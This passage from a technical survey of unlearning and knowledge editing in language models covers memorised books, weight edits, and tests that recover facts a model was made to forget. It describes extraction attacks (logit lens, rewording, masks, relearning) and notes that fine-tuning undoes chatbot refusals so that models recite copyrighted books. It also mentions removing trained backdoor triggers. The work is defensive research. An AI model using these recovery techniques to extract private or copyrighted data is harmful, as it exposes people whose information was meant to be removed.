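*CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a gradient-based method on the benchmark that gives more weight to tokens the model predicts with higher probability. With the strength parameter $\beta$ set to 1, each token's weight simplifies to its current probability, so a token at 99 per cent gets 99 times the weight of one at 1 per cent. This suits recited text, where nearly every token has a high probability. But grammar also makes many words highly predictable, and those get the same weight.

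Zhu and colleagues compared different forget sets for Harry Potter, as they did for hazardous knowledge. They scored the results with multiple-choice questions about the novels, which test knowledge rather than recitation. A synthetic textbook about the series worked better as a forget set than excerpts from the novels. This makes sense if the goal is to remove knowledge of the plot, since a textbook states the plot directly, while a page of dialogue may contain very little of it.

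### Which books a model can recite

The MUSE models had learned the novels in fine-tuning, so tests on them don't show what ordinary pretraining does. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers are known to have trained on.

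The researchers cut each book into overlapping windows of 100 tokens, starting a new one every ten characters, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. They prompt the model with the first 50 tokens of a window, then multiply the probabilities it assigns to each of the next 50 to get the chance that it continues with exactly the original text. They count a window as extracted if that chance is at least 0.1 per cent, or one success in a thousand attempts. Reaching this threshold requires an average probability of about 87 per cent for each token (a geometric mean), which a model rarely sustains over 50 tokens unless it has memorised them. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, the 30-billion-parameter Llama 1 had a probability of 35 per cent, so a user could expect to get it within three attempts.

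Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, it generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole text.

The difficulty of removing copyrighted text therefore varies with the book and the model. For most pairs of book and model, the model can recite little or none of the book, so there is little or nothing to remove. At the other extreme, suppose a model can recite a novel of 100,000 tokens, and an editor tries to stop it by making it get single words wrong. Because each window starts again from the correct text, the editor would have to introduce an error at least once every 50 tokens, or in at least 2,000 places.

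To avoid uncertainty about what a model has already been trained on, some experimenters write the books themselves. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) did this with short novels in *LUME*.

The findings also affect which standard of removal copyright law requires. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model holding a nearly complete book may be an infringing copy, even if nobody can practically extract the text, and US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. If courts accept this argument, suppressing the output would not be enough, especially for a developer who publishes the weights. The findings also make class actions harder, because a model may have memorised one plaintiff's book and not another's.

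### Removing memorised sequences

*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) compares 11 localised methods for stopping recitation. Five look for the neurons that matter most to the memorised sequences and switch them off. The other six set individual weights to zero, and the researchers devised five of these themselves.

The Subnet method trains a mask over the weights to find a small group responsible for the memorised sequences, then deletes that group. The same weights may also help the model with ordinary text, so BalancedSubnet penalises the mask during training for selecting weights that matter for sequences the model has not memorised.

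The researchers developed their methods mostly on small models that they trained on number sequences or Wikipedia text, with some sequences deliberately altered. They then applied eight of the methods to two versions of Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile. The memorised sequences came from earlier research and were not chosen for being copyrighted. The table shows the percentage of these sequences that each model still reproduced exactly. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. A value of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

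| Method | Level | 2.8B: reproduced | 2.8B: perplexity | 6.9B: reproduced | 6.9B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.5% | 22.0 | 89.3% | 19.5 |
| Slimming | Neurons | 31.9% | 23.2 | 58.0% | 20.1 |
| Hard Concrete | Neurons | 8.7% | 31.8 | 13.7% | 27.0 |
| Activations | Neurons | 8.9% | 27.9 | 7.1% | 25.5 |
| Greedy | Weights | 4.4% | 32.4 | 1.4% | 34.6 |
| Durable | Weights | 6.9% | 35.5 | 6.1% | 33.1 |
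| Durable, all layers together | Weights | 5.0% | 48.0 | 4.6% | 38.7 |
| Subnet | Weights | 9.9% | 30.1 | 3.2% | 29.4 |
| BalancedSubnet | Weights | 9.1% | 23.0 | 6.5% | 22.7 |

BalancedSubnet removed most of the recitation with the least harm to the models' performance, though perplexity still rose by about 5 per cent in the smaller model and 17 per cent in the larger one, which had more to remove. The edit took less than four minutes on the larger model, compared with about ten hours for Greedy.

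Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that editing weights removes memorisation better than editing neurons. Judging by perplexity, though, the penalty seems to matter more than the choice between weights and neurons. Without the penalty, Subnet, which edits weights, did more damage than the Activations method, which switches off whole neurons.

Difficulty can also vary within one kind of text, as results from the small models show. In the Wikipedia models, nearly every method eliminated memorised sentences containing random changes. The researchers had also trained "backdoors" into the models, which are trigger phrases after which the model repeats a fixed token. Of the 11 methods, only BalancedSubnet removed these completely, and the five neuron methods removed none. But in the number-sequence models, three of the neuron methods removed nearly all the backdoors, so the difficulty did not come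 from the backdoor alone.

### Whether passages have weights of their own

Sequences that experimenters have altered at random may be unusually easy to remove. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports that models could lose atypical inserted sequences with little harm, while removing naturally occurring passages tended to make the models worse overall. Its theoretical explanation, based on a simplified model, is that training tends to store an ordinary passage in directions the network already uses for language in general, so removing the passage later must disturb those directions too. To avoid this entanglement, the paper proposes isolating memorised text during training instead of looking for it afterwards.

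In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found that curvature partly separates the weight directions that serve single memorised passages from those that most text relies on. Curvature is how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights move in a given direction. The error on a memorised passage is very sensitive to small weight changes, but in a different direction for each passage. When curvature is averaged over a lot of text, the directions that serve single passages therefore look nearly flat, while those that most text relies on keep a moderate curvature.

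To use this, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through a model and recorded the inputs to each feed-forward matrix $W$ and the gradients at its output. Let $v_j$ be the principal directions of the inputs and $u_i$ those of the gradients, with strengths $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$. The matrix is then a sum of components,

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$$

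and $\lambda_i \mu_j$ estimates the curvature of each. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature, up to a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest. It needs no list of memorised passages.

In one layer of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, memorised text activated the flattest half of the input directions 23 per cent more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the most curved tenth 26 per cent more strongly than memorised text did. These are differences of degree, so the two kinds of text share weights. The edit still matched BalancedSubnet on the passages that BalancedSubnet had targeted, and it suppressed far more recitation of passages outside the forget set, with lower perplexity.

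The edit also made the model worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, although it could still reason logically and answer questions about a supplied text. Recitation and factual recall evidently depend on some of the same rarely used directions, so it is hard to remove one without harming the other. The method also can't target a single novel, so it would suit a developer who wants less recitation overall better than a publisher who wants a particular book removed. Merullo and colleagues think that memorisation is hard to pinpoint and probably spread widely through a model.

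### Editing long text

ROME and MEMIT edit at the position of a subject's name, but a page of prose has no single subject. The choice of position matters even for short facts. In *Everything is Editable* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2025), moving the edit from the end of the subject's name to the end of the question reduced ROME's accuracy from 77.9 to 44.1 per cent and MEMIT's from 74.8 to 37.6 per cent.

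Their own method, UnKE, changes both the position and the part of the model that it edits. It works at the last token of the prompt, where the model has processed every preceding word, and it adjusts one entire layer, attention included. Let $h_n$ be the running state at that token after layer 7. The editor first finds a replacement, $k^*$, that makes the whole of the new text likely. Then the editor trains the layer's weights $\theta$ to minimise

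$$\sum_{\text{sample text}} \|h_\theta - h\|^2 + \sum_{j<n} \|h_{\theta,j} - h_j\|^2 + \|h_{\theta,n} - k^*\|^2$$

The first term preserves the layer's outputs for a sample of other text, the second preserves its outputs for the earlier words of the prompt, and the last produces the new state.

In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the model's answers after editing with UnKE had a ROUGE-L score of 98.7 against the intended long text, compared with 45.1 for ROME and 41.0 for MEMIT. UnKE scored 77.7 on reworded questions but only 42.5 on questions about individual facts in the new text. The model had learned to recite the text but mostly could not answer questions about it. This is the opposite of the Harry Potter result, in which the model could still answer questions after it stopped reciting the text.

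*Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (Xiong, Tan and Chen, 2025) found that well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning did better overall. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it scored 97.1 on reworded questions, compared with 79.3 for UnKE. The paper also checked whether the edited models still gave their old answers on unrelated matters, which earlier tests had checked only with MMLU. The overlap with the old answers was 50 per cent after fine-tuning and 54 per cent after UnKE. Different wording doesn't always mean lost knowledge, and similarity in meaning was higher, at about 81 and 82 per cent. Still, the edits changed much more than the small changes in MMLU scores had suggested.

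These experiments all write new text into a model, and none tests deletion. An editor could use UnKE to make the model refuse after the opening line of *The Ferryman's Ledger*, but a prompt that started on page 40 would produce a different state at the last token, and the refusal might not appear. Deletion has to block every prompt that could retrieve the text, which is a stricter requirement than the single reliable prompt that insertion needs.

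### Recitation after fine-tuning

Developers of commercial chatbots usually rely on refusals and filters to prevent recitation. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how well these protections survive fine-tuning in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7 per cent of each test book, counting runs of at least five matching words, and no run was longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning on other books, the three models reproduced as much as 85 to 90 per cent of some test books, with single runs of more than 460 words.

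The headline percentages combine many attempts and include a lot of short matches. When the models had trained on a different author's work, about three-quarters of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and under 6 per cent were in runs of 50 or more. Long runs were much more common for some books. In GPT-4o's output, runs of at least 50 words covered 69 per cent of *Coraline*.

The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 allows a closer check because its developer published the weights from before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. The earlier version readily recited text from the books, while the later one hardly did. Fine-tuning the later version restored most of the recitation, so the assistant training had suppressed the text without removing it.

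Nobody had edited these models to delete the books, so the result doesn't show that a localised edit would fail in the same way. It does suggest that such an edit would have to stop many different prompts from producing the same text. One passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different prompts from across the novel.

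## Tests of whether removed facts can be recovered

When a model stops giving an answer, either the information is gone from its weights or something is keeping it out of the output. Ordinary questions can't distinguish between the two, so a missing answer is weak evidence of removal. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes models that, after fine-tuning on an updated fact, gave only the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A test that recovers the fact without supplying it shows that the model still held it, but a failed test is only provisional evidence of removal.

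### Twenty guesses at a deleted answer

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used ROME or MEMIT to delete facts from GPT-J, then tried to recover them. They chose 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from ZsRE that the model knew and that had one-token answers, and deleted them one at a time. In the basic version, the edit replaced the answer with the word "dummy".

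They counted an attempt as successful if the old answer was among 20 candidates, and give three reasons for allowing several guesses. A thief can often try several passwords on an account. Someone who wants to harass a person can write to every address on a list without knowing which is right. And a person who asked a company to delete their address would hardly be satisfied if the model still reliably included it in a short list of guesses.

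The researchers recovered deleted answers in two ways. They read the model's internal states with the logit lens, because a deleted answer often ranked high in the middle layers and disappeared only near the end. They also reworded the question and sampled several replies. After ROME edits to CounterFact facts, reading the internal states recovered 38 per cent of the deleted answers and rewording recovered 29 per cent. Even with a single guess, reading the internal states recovered 18 per cent. The 89 per cent that the paper highlights came from reading the internal states after MEMIT edits to ZsRE facts.

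The chance of finding a fact by luck in 20 guesses depends on how many answers are possible. Someone who knows only that Lake Orven is in Europe could list 20 of the continent's 45 or so countries and include the right one almost half the time. For a random seven-digit phone number, a list of 20 guesses would include the right one about two times in a million. Some of the recovered encyclopaedic facts may therefore be lucky guesses, but luck is a poor explanation for a recovery rate of 89 per cent.

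The most effective defence was Max-Entropy, one of the methods compared with REVS. It pushes the model towards giving all words equal probability, in the middle layers as well as in the output. The table shows how often Patil and colleagues still recovered the answer with the better of two ways of reading the internal states.

| Facts | Edit | Internal states, "dummy" | Internal states, Max-Entropy | Rewording, "dummy" | Rewording, Max-Entropy |
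|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | ROME | 37.7% | 2.4% | 29.0% | 27.9% |
| CounterFact | MEMIT | 72.6% | 39.0% | 49.3% | 50.8% |
| ZsRE | ROME | 59.1% | 2.9% | 13.0% | 18.5% |
| ZsRE | MEMIT | 88.6% | 39.9% | 29.3% | 29.7% |

With ROME, the defence nearly eliminated recovery from internal states but made little difference to recovery by rewording the prompt. With MEMIT, attacks on the internal states still recovered almost 40 per cent of the answers. The researchers suggest that spreading an edit over several layers may make it more vulnerable, but note that their MEMIT edits may simply have been weaker.

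Including some rewordings in the edit blocked recovery by rewording only when the test used exactly the same ones. A more aggressive edit reduced recovery but also cut accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 points. Writing in a false answer was the worst option on CounterFact, where the true answer could still be recovered from the model's internal states for more than 98 per cent of facts.

### How an edit can leave the old answer in place

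In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that ROME and MEMIT edits to very different facts depend on a shared set of weights. They replaced CounterFact answers with false ones in three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained a single mask that switches off the same weights whatever the fact, between 4.5 and 15.3 per cent of an edited matrix.

On edits not used to train it, the mask made the old answer more probable than the new one in 68 to 82 per cent of cases, up from at most 7.2 per cent before masking. The mask had no information about these subjects, so the knowledge linking them to their old answers must have survived in the model. Making the old answer more probable than the new one is a fairly low standard for recovery, but the masked model's top answer also matched the original model's in 60 to 78 per cent of cases.

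The edit probably works by overwhelming the old answer. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times larger than normal. Attention in later layers then concentrated on this signal, while the later feed-forward blocks behaved much as before. The mask removed the excess attention. When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent.

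This supports the explanation in the Lake Orven example, where an edit at layer 6 outweighed layers 16 to 18 without changing them. The experiment used false answers rather than refusals and didn't include AlphaEdit, so applying the result to every kind of deletion means extrapolating somewhat.

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to an ordinary prompt but goes back to the old one when certain text comes first, such as an encyclopaedia summary about the old answer. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, AlphaEdit had perfect efficacy on the ordinary prompts, but the model reverted in 72.5 per cent of cases after such a summary. The researchers kept only facts on which models edited with ROME, MEMIT or an older method, MEND, had already reverted, so this isn't a general failure rate.

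Analysis with the logit lens linked much of the effect to attention heads, the units that work in parallel inside an attention block. Some heads in later layers brought the old answer to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts. The extra text also seemed to stop the new answer from building up at the subject's name in earlier layers.

In Llama 3 edited with ROME, switching off the most prominent heads lowered the old answer's average probability from 57.2 to 35.6 per cent and raised the new answer's from 16.5 to 20.7 per cent. The heads therefore contribute to the reversal but don't fully explain it. In several of these heads, a tenth of the directions in the output matrix were enough to put the old answer among the top five words in over 60 per cent of cases, compared with less than 7 per cent for the new answer.

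All the prompts included the old answer or text about it, so some heads may have copied it from the prompt instead of recalling it. Someone who writes such a prompt usually already knows or suspects the answer. The result therefore supports the claim that edits are fragile more strongly than the claim that an outsider could extract an unknown fact. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in models after unlearning, where removing the most important tenth of directions cut the old answer's probability from 54.0 to 29.0 per cent.

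The two accounts of attention are compatible. Attention to an unusually strong edited signal can suppress the old answer in ordinary prompts, and other attention heads can restore it when extra text weakens that signal.

### Neurons that mask a fact

Gradient-based unlearning can also hide a fact without erasing it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, distinguish between the two by estimating how much each neuron raises or lowers the probability of the old answer. For a neuron with activation $h$, the estimate is

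$$A = h \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h}$$

where $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the old answer $y$ to question $x$. A positive value means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative value means that it works against it.

Suppose three neurons each add two points to the score for "Norway". Erasing the fact would reduce their contributions to zero. Masking it would leave all six points in place and add other neurons that subtract six. The model would give the same output in both cases, but if later training halved the masking neurons' effect, three points would come back.

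Yang and colleagues found that common unlearning methods mostly masked facts rather than removing them. They tested the methods on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, using facts about celebrities that the model had learned in pretraining. The methods generally increased negative influence on the old answers more than they reduced positive influence. The team's own method, SSIUU, is gradient difference with an added penalty that discourages the growth of negative influence.

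They then retrained each model on either a tenth of the forgotten facts or 1,000 unrelated instructions, and measured its accuracy on the forgotten facts that were not in the retraining data. Every model scored zero before retraining. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Method | Llama 3.2, after forgotten facts | Llama 3.2, after unrelated text | Qwen 2.5, after forgotten facts | Qwen 2.5, after unrelated text |
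|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 16.7 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 18.2 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 14.3 | 42.1 | 23.8 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 13.0 |

The researchers treat 33 per cent as the score for random answers in their rule for when to stop unlearning. Many of the lower figures could therefore reflect guessing rather than recovered knowledge. The clearest case of recovery is gradient ascent on Qwen 2.5, where training on unrelated instructions raised accuracy to 63.6 per cent. SSIUU's low scores suggest that limiting the growth of masking neurons makes deletion more durable. The researchers did not test localised edits such as ROME.

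### Transplanting internal states between models

The logit lens can also miss a fact that later layers can still use, if unlearning has changed how the model represents it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) avoids this problem by copying an internal state from one model into another and letting the remaining layers process it. Causal tracing works similarly, but copies states between two runs of the same model.

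Their Unlearning Depth Score needs three models. The first has learned both the forget set and the retain set, the second is a reference trained without the forget set, and the third is the unlearned model under test. For each fact, the calculation has three steps:

1. Replace the first model's state at layer $l$ with the reference model's state, at the positions where the model predicts the answer. Record how far the average log-probability of the answer falls, and call this $\Delta_l^R$.
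2. Do the same with the unlearned model's state, and call the fall $\Delta_l^U$.
3. Calculate the ratio of the second fall to the first at every layer where the first is above 0.05, and average these ratios, giving more weight to layers where the reference caused a larger fall.

With each ratio limited to between 0 and 1, the score is

$$\mathrm{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^R \,\mathrm{clip}\left(\Delta_l^U/\Delta_l^R,\, 0,\, 1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^R}$$

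If the reference states cause falls of 1 and 2 at two layers, and the unlearned model's states cause falls of 0.1 and 0.5, the score is 0.6 divided by 3, or 0.2, so most of the information is still usable. A score of 1 means the unlearned model's states are no more useful for predicting the answer than those of a model that never learned the fact.

Lee and colleagues checked the score on 30 models that had learned TOFU's forget set and 30 that had not. Given a random model from each group, the score ranked the two in the right order 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 92.7 per cent for a score based on the logit lens. In one example, the logit lens indicated 80 per cent erasure, but the transplant test indicated only 21 per cent. A failed logit-lens attack is therefore limited evidence of removal, and so are REVS's resistance scores.

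The researchers also examined one model that had learned to answer "I don't know" to questions from TOFU's forget set. The score varied greatly with the type of answer.

| Type of answer | Number of questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | 0.624 |
| Person's name | 15 | 0.025 |
| Book or other title | 88 | 0.038 |
| Biographical detail | 75 | 0.049 |
| Description | 162 | 0.042 |

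Every row used the same method and the same model, which had learned the facts in the same way. This makes the comparison cleaner than most, but it included only 21 yes/no questions, which make up 6 per cent of the items and account for nearly half of the total score. Results for names, titles and the other types barely differed.

Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" partly negates "yes", so training the model to say it alters deeper layers, whereas it has no such relation to a name. The measurement may also contribute to the difference. A model that has never learned a fact can still give "yes" a probability of about one half, which makes the log-probability only about 0.7 lower than certainty would. It may give an unfamiliar name a far lower probability. The reference fall in log-probability is therefore probably smaller for yes/no questions, so a modest disturbance from unlearning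 can look like a large share of it.

Like TOFU's own forgetting test, the score depends on a reference model. Without the reference, researchers can still rank models in almost the same order, but they can't tell from the score how close a model is to complete removal. The experiments covered only fine-tuned facts.

### Training on some facts and testing others

In a relearning test, researchers train a model on some of the facts it was made to unlearn and check whether it also recovers others. Guo and colleagues used such a test on localised edits. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a version designed to distinguish facts that are hidden in the weights from facts that are missing from them.

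They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose somebody wants to remove the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, which is 1948. If the correct year had instead been 1949, a model that had truly lost the fact should end up with the same weights, apart from chance differences in training. Formally, if $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure, the mutual information must be zero:

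$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity helps in predicting another. Nobody can calculate it directly for a large language model, so the researchers remove a set of facts and split it into two groups, $T$ and $V$. They retrain the model on $T$ and test it on $V$. If unlearning mainly trained the model to suppress this type of answer, retraining on $T$ should also restore the answers in $V$. If the answers in $V$ are gone from the weights and can't be inferred from $T$, the model should still do no better than guessing on $V$.

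The main experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and four datasets, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. Three datasets covered pretrained knowledge: the dates of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from MMLU, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. The fourth contained random birth years for invented people, which the researchers taught the model before unlearning. They ran unlearning on plain text but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't succeed just by blocking one format.

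The unlearning methods tested were gradient difference, RMU and training on all the wrong options for each question. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. When unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5 per cent, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method on the three datasets of facts learned in pretraining. On the dates, even RMU strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25 per cent left most of the forgotten answers recoverable.

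The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because it doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 65 per cent and the unlearned model scored 57 per cent after retraining, the recovery rate would be 88 per cent. With four options, guessing would score 25 per cent, so the share of above-chance accuracy recovered would be 80 per cent, which would still be far from removal.

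For the invented birth years, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but high for RMU. At a rate that low, accuracy is not far from the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the first two methods may have removed much of what fine-tuning had added. Deeb and Roger suspect that such additions are fairly superficial and easy to reverse, and warn that tests on fine-tuned facts can overstate how well a method works on pretrained ones. However, they had only one fine-tuned dataset. In a blog post about the paper, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger writes that no method came close to halving accuracy after retraining on any dataset, which doesn't match the low recovery rates for birth years.

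The relearning test may also miss facts that a method hides separately. Retraining on other facts might not undo a ROME edit, because each edit has its own key and value. In a related experiment, Deeb and Roger taught a model birth years through the first half of its layers. They then made it unlearn some of them, while preserving other people's, by changing only the second half, so the information had to remain in the first. Accuracy on the forgotten birth years fell to 35 per cent, and retraining restored it to 83 per cent. The test therefore works in at least one case where a model hides particular people's facts, but a single unlearning process hid them all. The shared mask of Holmov and colleagues suggests that separate ROME edits have more in common than their formula implies, so retraining might undo them too, but their experiment didn't test this.

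### Whether retraining teaches the facts again

The extra training in a relearning test may teach the model the facts again instead of revealing that it still had them. This is a serious problem if researchers retrain on the same facts they later test, because any model can learn those. It can also affect tests on related facts, as in Guo and colleagues' study, where retraining on half of the basketball players showed the model which sport the rest played.

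Deeb and Roger avoid this by choosing facts that give little information about one another. For example, one invented person's birth year is unrelated to another's. They confirmed this by retraining a model that had never learned any of the facts. Its accuracy on the test group reached at most 31.2 per cent, so a much higher score in an unlearned model must come from information in its weights.

No such control exists for pretrained facts, because every version of the model has already learned them. The MMLU experiment reduces the risk by retraining on some subjects and testing others. Retraining on law teaches a model little about anatomy, although it can teach the model to answer multiple-choice questions again. Retraining on unrelated text also reduces the risk, as in the gradient ascent result on Qwen 2.5 and chatbots' recall of books after fine-tuning on other books.

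A reader of Roger's post objected that the test could show recovery even after a complete removal. If a perfect procedure cut everything about Harry Potter out of a model, the gap it left might itself indicate what was missing, so that a little training on the novels would restore the rest. Roger replied that if fine-tuning can easily restore the information from that gap, a person misusing the model might be able to do the same.

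For arbitrary facts, the mathematics supports Roger. If someone can work out from a gap in the weights that an invented person was born in 1971 and not 1972, the gap contains information about the answer, so the mutual information isn't zero. The objection is stronger for a novel or a scientific field, because some parts help to predict others. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that they can't easily build suitable test groups for a capability such as programming.

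A deleted fact can also be recovered by deducing it from connected facts that remain in the model. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on invented family relationships and biographies. None of the methods tested could block the relevant deductions for even one fact while keeping the model useful.

### Facts that return after later edits

A deletion can also weaken without any attempt to reverse it, because later changes to the weights can affect whatever suppresses the fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes experiments in which a model learned facts one after another until it could no longer answer questions about some of the earlier ones. For facts learned from repeated statements, about 69 per cent of the original gain in log-probability remained. When the model failed, it mostly gave the newest fact instead.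 Nobody had tried to delete these facts, but the result suggests that later training can hide earlier facts without erasing them.

In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, Schessl (2026) tested successive deletions on three models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion parameters. He used AI Engram, a method that calculates a change to the weights from examples of the target fact. He first deleted the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris, then the one between the Colosseum and Rome, and then the one between insulin and the pancreas. After each step, he measured the negative log-probability of the correct answers, which is higher when the model assigns them a lower probability.

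In Qwen2, the smallest model, this figure for the Eiffel Tower rose from 0.05 to 8.91 after the first deletion, then fell to 5.21 after the second and 4.85 after the third. The answer's average probability per token therefore fell from about 95 per cent to 0.01 per cent, then rose to 0.8 per cent. That was an increase of nearly 60 times without any further training on the answer, though the answer was still very unlikely. In Qwen3, the figure fell from 13.20 to 9.88 after the insulin deletion. The result was weak in the third model, TinyLlama, which isn't surprising because it had barely learned the fact before the deletions.

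Schessl's paper covers only six facts and has no repeated runs. Some of the edits also caused general damage to the model. In one sequence on Qwen2, deleting the Colosseum fact made the insulin answer far less likely before the insulin fact was targeted. This damage makes it hard to distinguish the return of a fact from wider disturbance. The experiment also doesn't show whether larger models, or models edited with ROME or MEMIT, behave the same way.

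The order of deletions mattered too. In Qwen3, deleting facts about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre in one order left the Colosseum fact nearly intact, with a figure of 0.85, but the reverse order raised that figure to 6.50. A developer therefore can't predict the result of a series of edits by testing each one separately. Schessl recommends rechecking deleted facts after every later edit, so a company that receives regular erasure requests would have to retest all its earlier deletions each time.

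## Experiments that compare kinds of information under the same conditions

Most comparisons between kinds of information also vary something else, such as the subject matter in Li and colleagues' tests, the tuning of the edits in the REVS experiments or the coverage of WMDP's forget corpus. In a fairer experiment, researchers teach one model several kinds of information, remove them all in the same way and measure the removal with the same test. They can also keep the information the same and change one thing about how the model learns it.

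### Five rival explanations

Suppose an edit removes Marta Kellner's phone number from a model but fails to remove a page of *The Ferryman's Ledger*. At least five explanations are possible, and each implies a different result if an experimenter changes the conditions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Storage: the model holds the number and the page in different places, or one compactly and the other widely | Confining both to known weights during training would make them about equally easy to remove |
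| Exposure: the model saw one of them more often, or later in training | Showing the model both equally often, at the same stage, would eliminate the difference |
| Entanglement: the page shares more internal representations with material that must stay | The difference would survive equal exposure, and any fact would be harder to remove if closely connected facts had to stay |
| Breadth: the page is a much larger target | Single facts would be easier to remove than large groups of facts |
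| Tests: researchers scored the two differently | Using the same test for both would shrink or reverse the difference |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and they overlap. Entanglement, for example, is partly about storage, since two things that depend on the same weights are hard to change separately. A broad target also tends to have more neighbours than a narrow one. An experiment can therefore rule out an explanation more easily than prove one.

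### Repetition and timing

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They randomly chose how many times each text appeared, from 0 to 256. Models whose training data included only one of these categories behaved like the model trained on all of them, so the categories barely interfered with one another.

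With the same number of repetitions, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the texts less strongly than one trained on 100 billion. When the researchers inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. When they inserted them only during the last quarter, they could extract more of the texts than when they spread the repetitions over the whole run. Fine-tuned facts are always among the last things a model learns, so timing could explain some of the difference between pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge.

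The models memorised occupations, email addresses and long random identifiers differently from other details in the same biography, so exposure doesn't explain everything. But a book's popularity made almost no difference to memorisation once the number of repetitions was equal.

The results also depended on the test. For Wikipedia passages that appeared four times in the 8-billion-parameter model's training data, the probabilities it assigned to the text revealed some memorisation, but a test for exact reproduction detected none until the passages had appeared 16 times. For biographies repeated 16 times, an attacker who supplied most of the other details could infer the missing detail almost every time, while an attacker who supplied only the name did much worse.

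All these results describe what a model has memorised before anyone tries to remove it. So unless an experiment comparing the removal of phone numbers and novels matches how often and when the model saw each in training, the model will have memorised one more strongly than the other at the start.

### Random strings and ordinary stories

*Memorization Sinks* found that ordinary passages are harder to remove than atypical strings, using something close to a direct comparison. In one condition, the researchers trained a small model on 20,000 simple stories plus another 100 stories repeated 128 times each. In the other, they attached a random string of tokens to each of the 100 repeated stories. They then used two methods to look for the neurons responsible for the memorised text, and switched those neurons off.

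One method was integrated gradients, the type of score that DEPN uses to find privacy neurons. It removed the random strings very effectively but the stories poorly. The other method, pruning, did not remove either well, and it damaged the model more when the target was a story.

Both conditions used the same number of repetitions, the same locating methods and the same measure of damage, so differences in exposure or testing are unlikely to explain the gap. The paper attributes it to entanglement, which fits well. A real phone number is probably somewhat more entangled than a random string because it shares digits with dates, prices and arithmetic.

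### Novels and biographies in one model

*LUME*, the benchmark by Ramakrishna and colleagues that uses invented short novels, also contains two kinds of biography. Its three forget sets are:

- 199 invented stories of 150 to 200 words
- 203 biographies of invented people, each with a birthday, social security number, phone number, email address and home address
- 295 real biographies of 100 to 200 words from Wikipedia

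Each has a retain set of nearly the same size. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of OLMo, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, until they could recite all the texts. To test each text, they asked the model to continue it from a random point in its second half and to answer short-answer questions.

None of the four standard unlearning methods tested could remove one half of the material and keep the other. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and KL minimisation drove the scores on both halves to zero for all three kinds of text, though with gradient difference the model later recovered some of the material it was meant to keep. NPO did less damage, but its scores were also falling.

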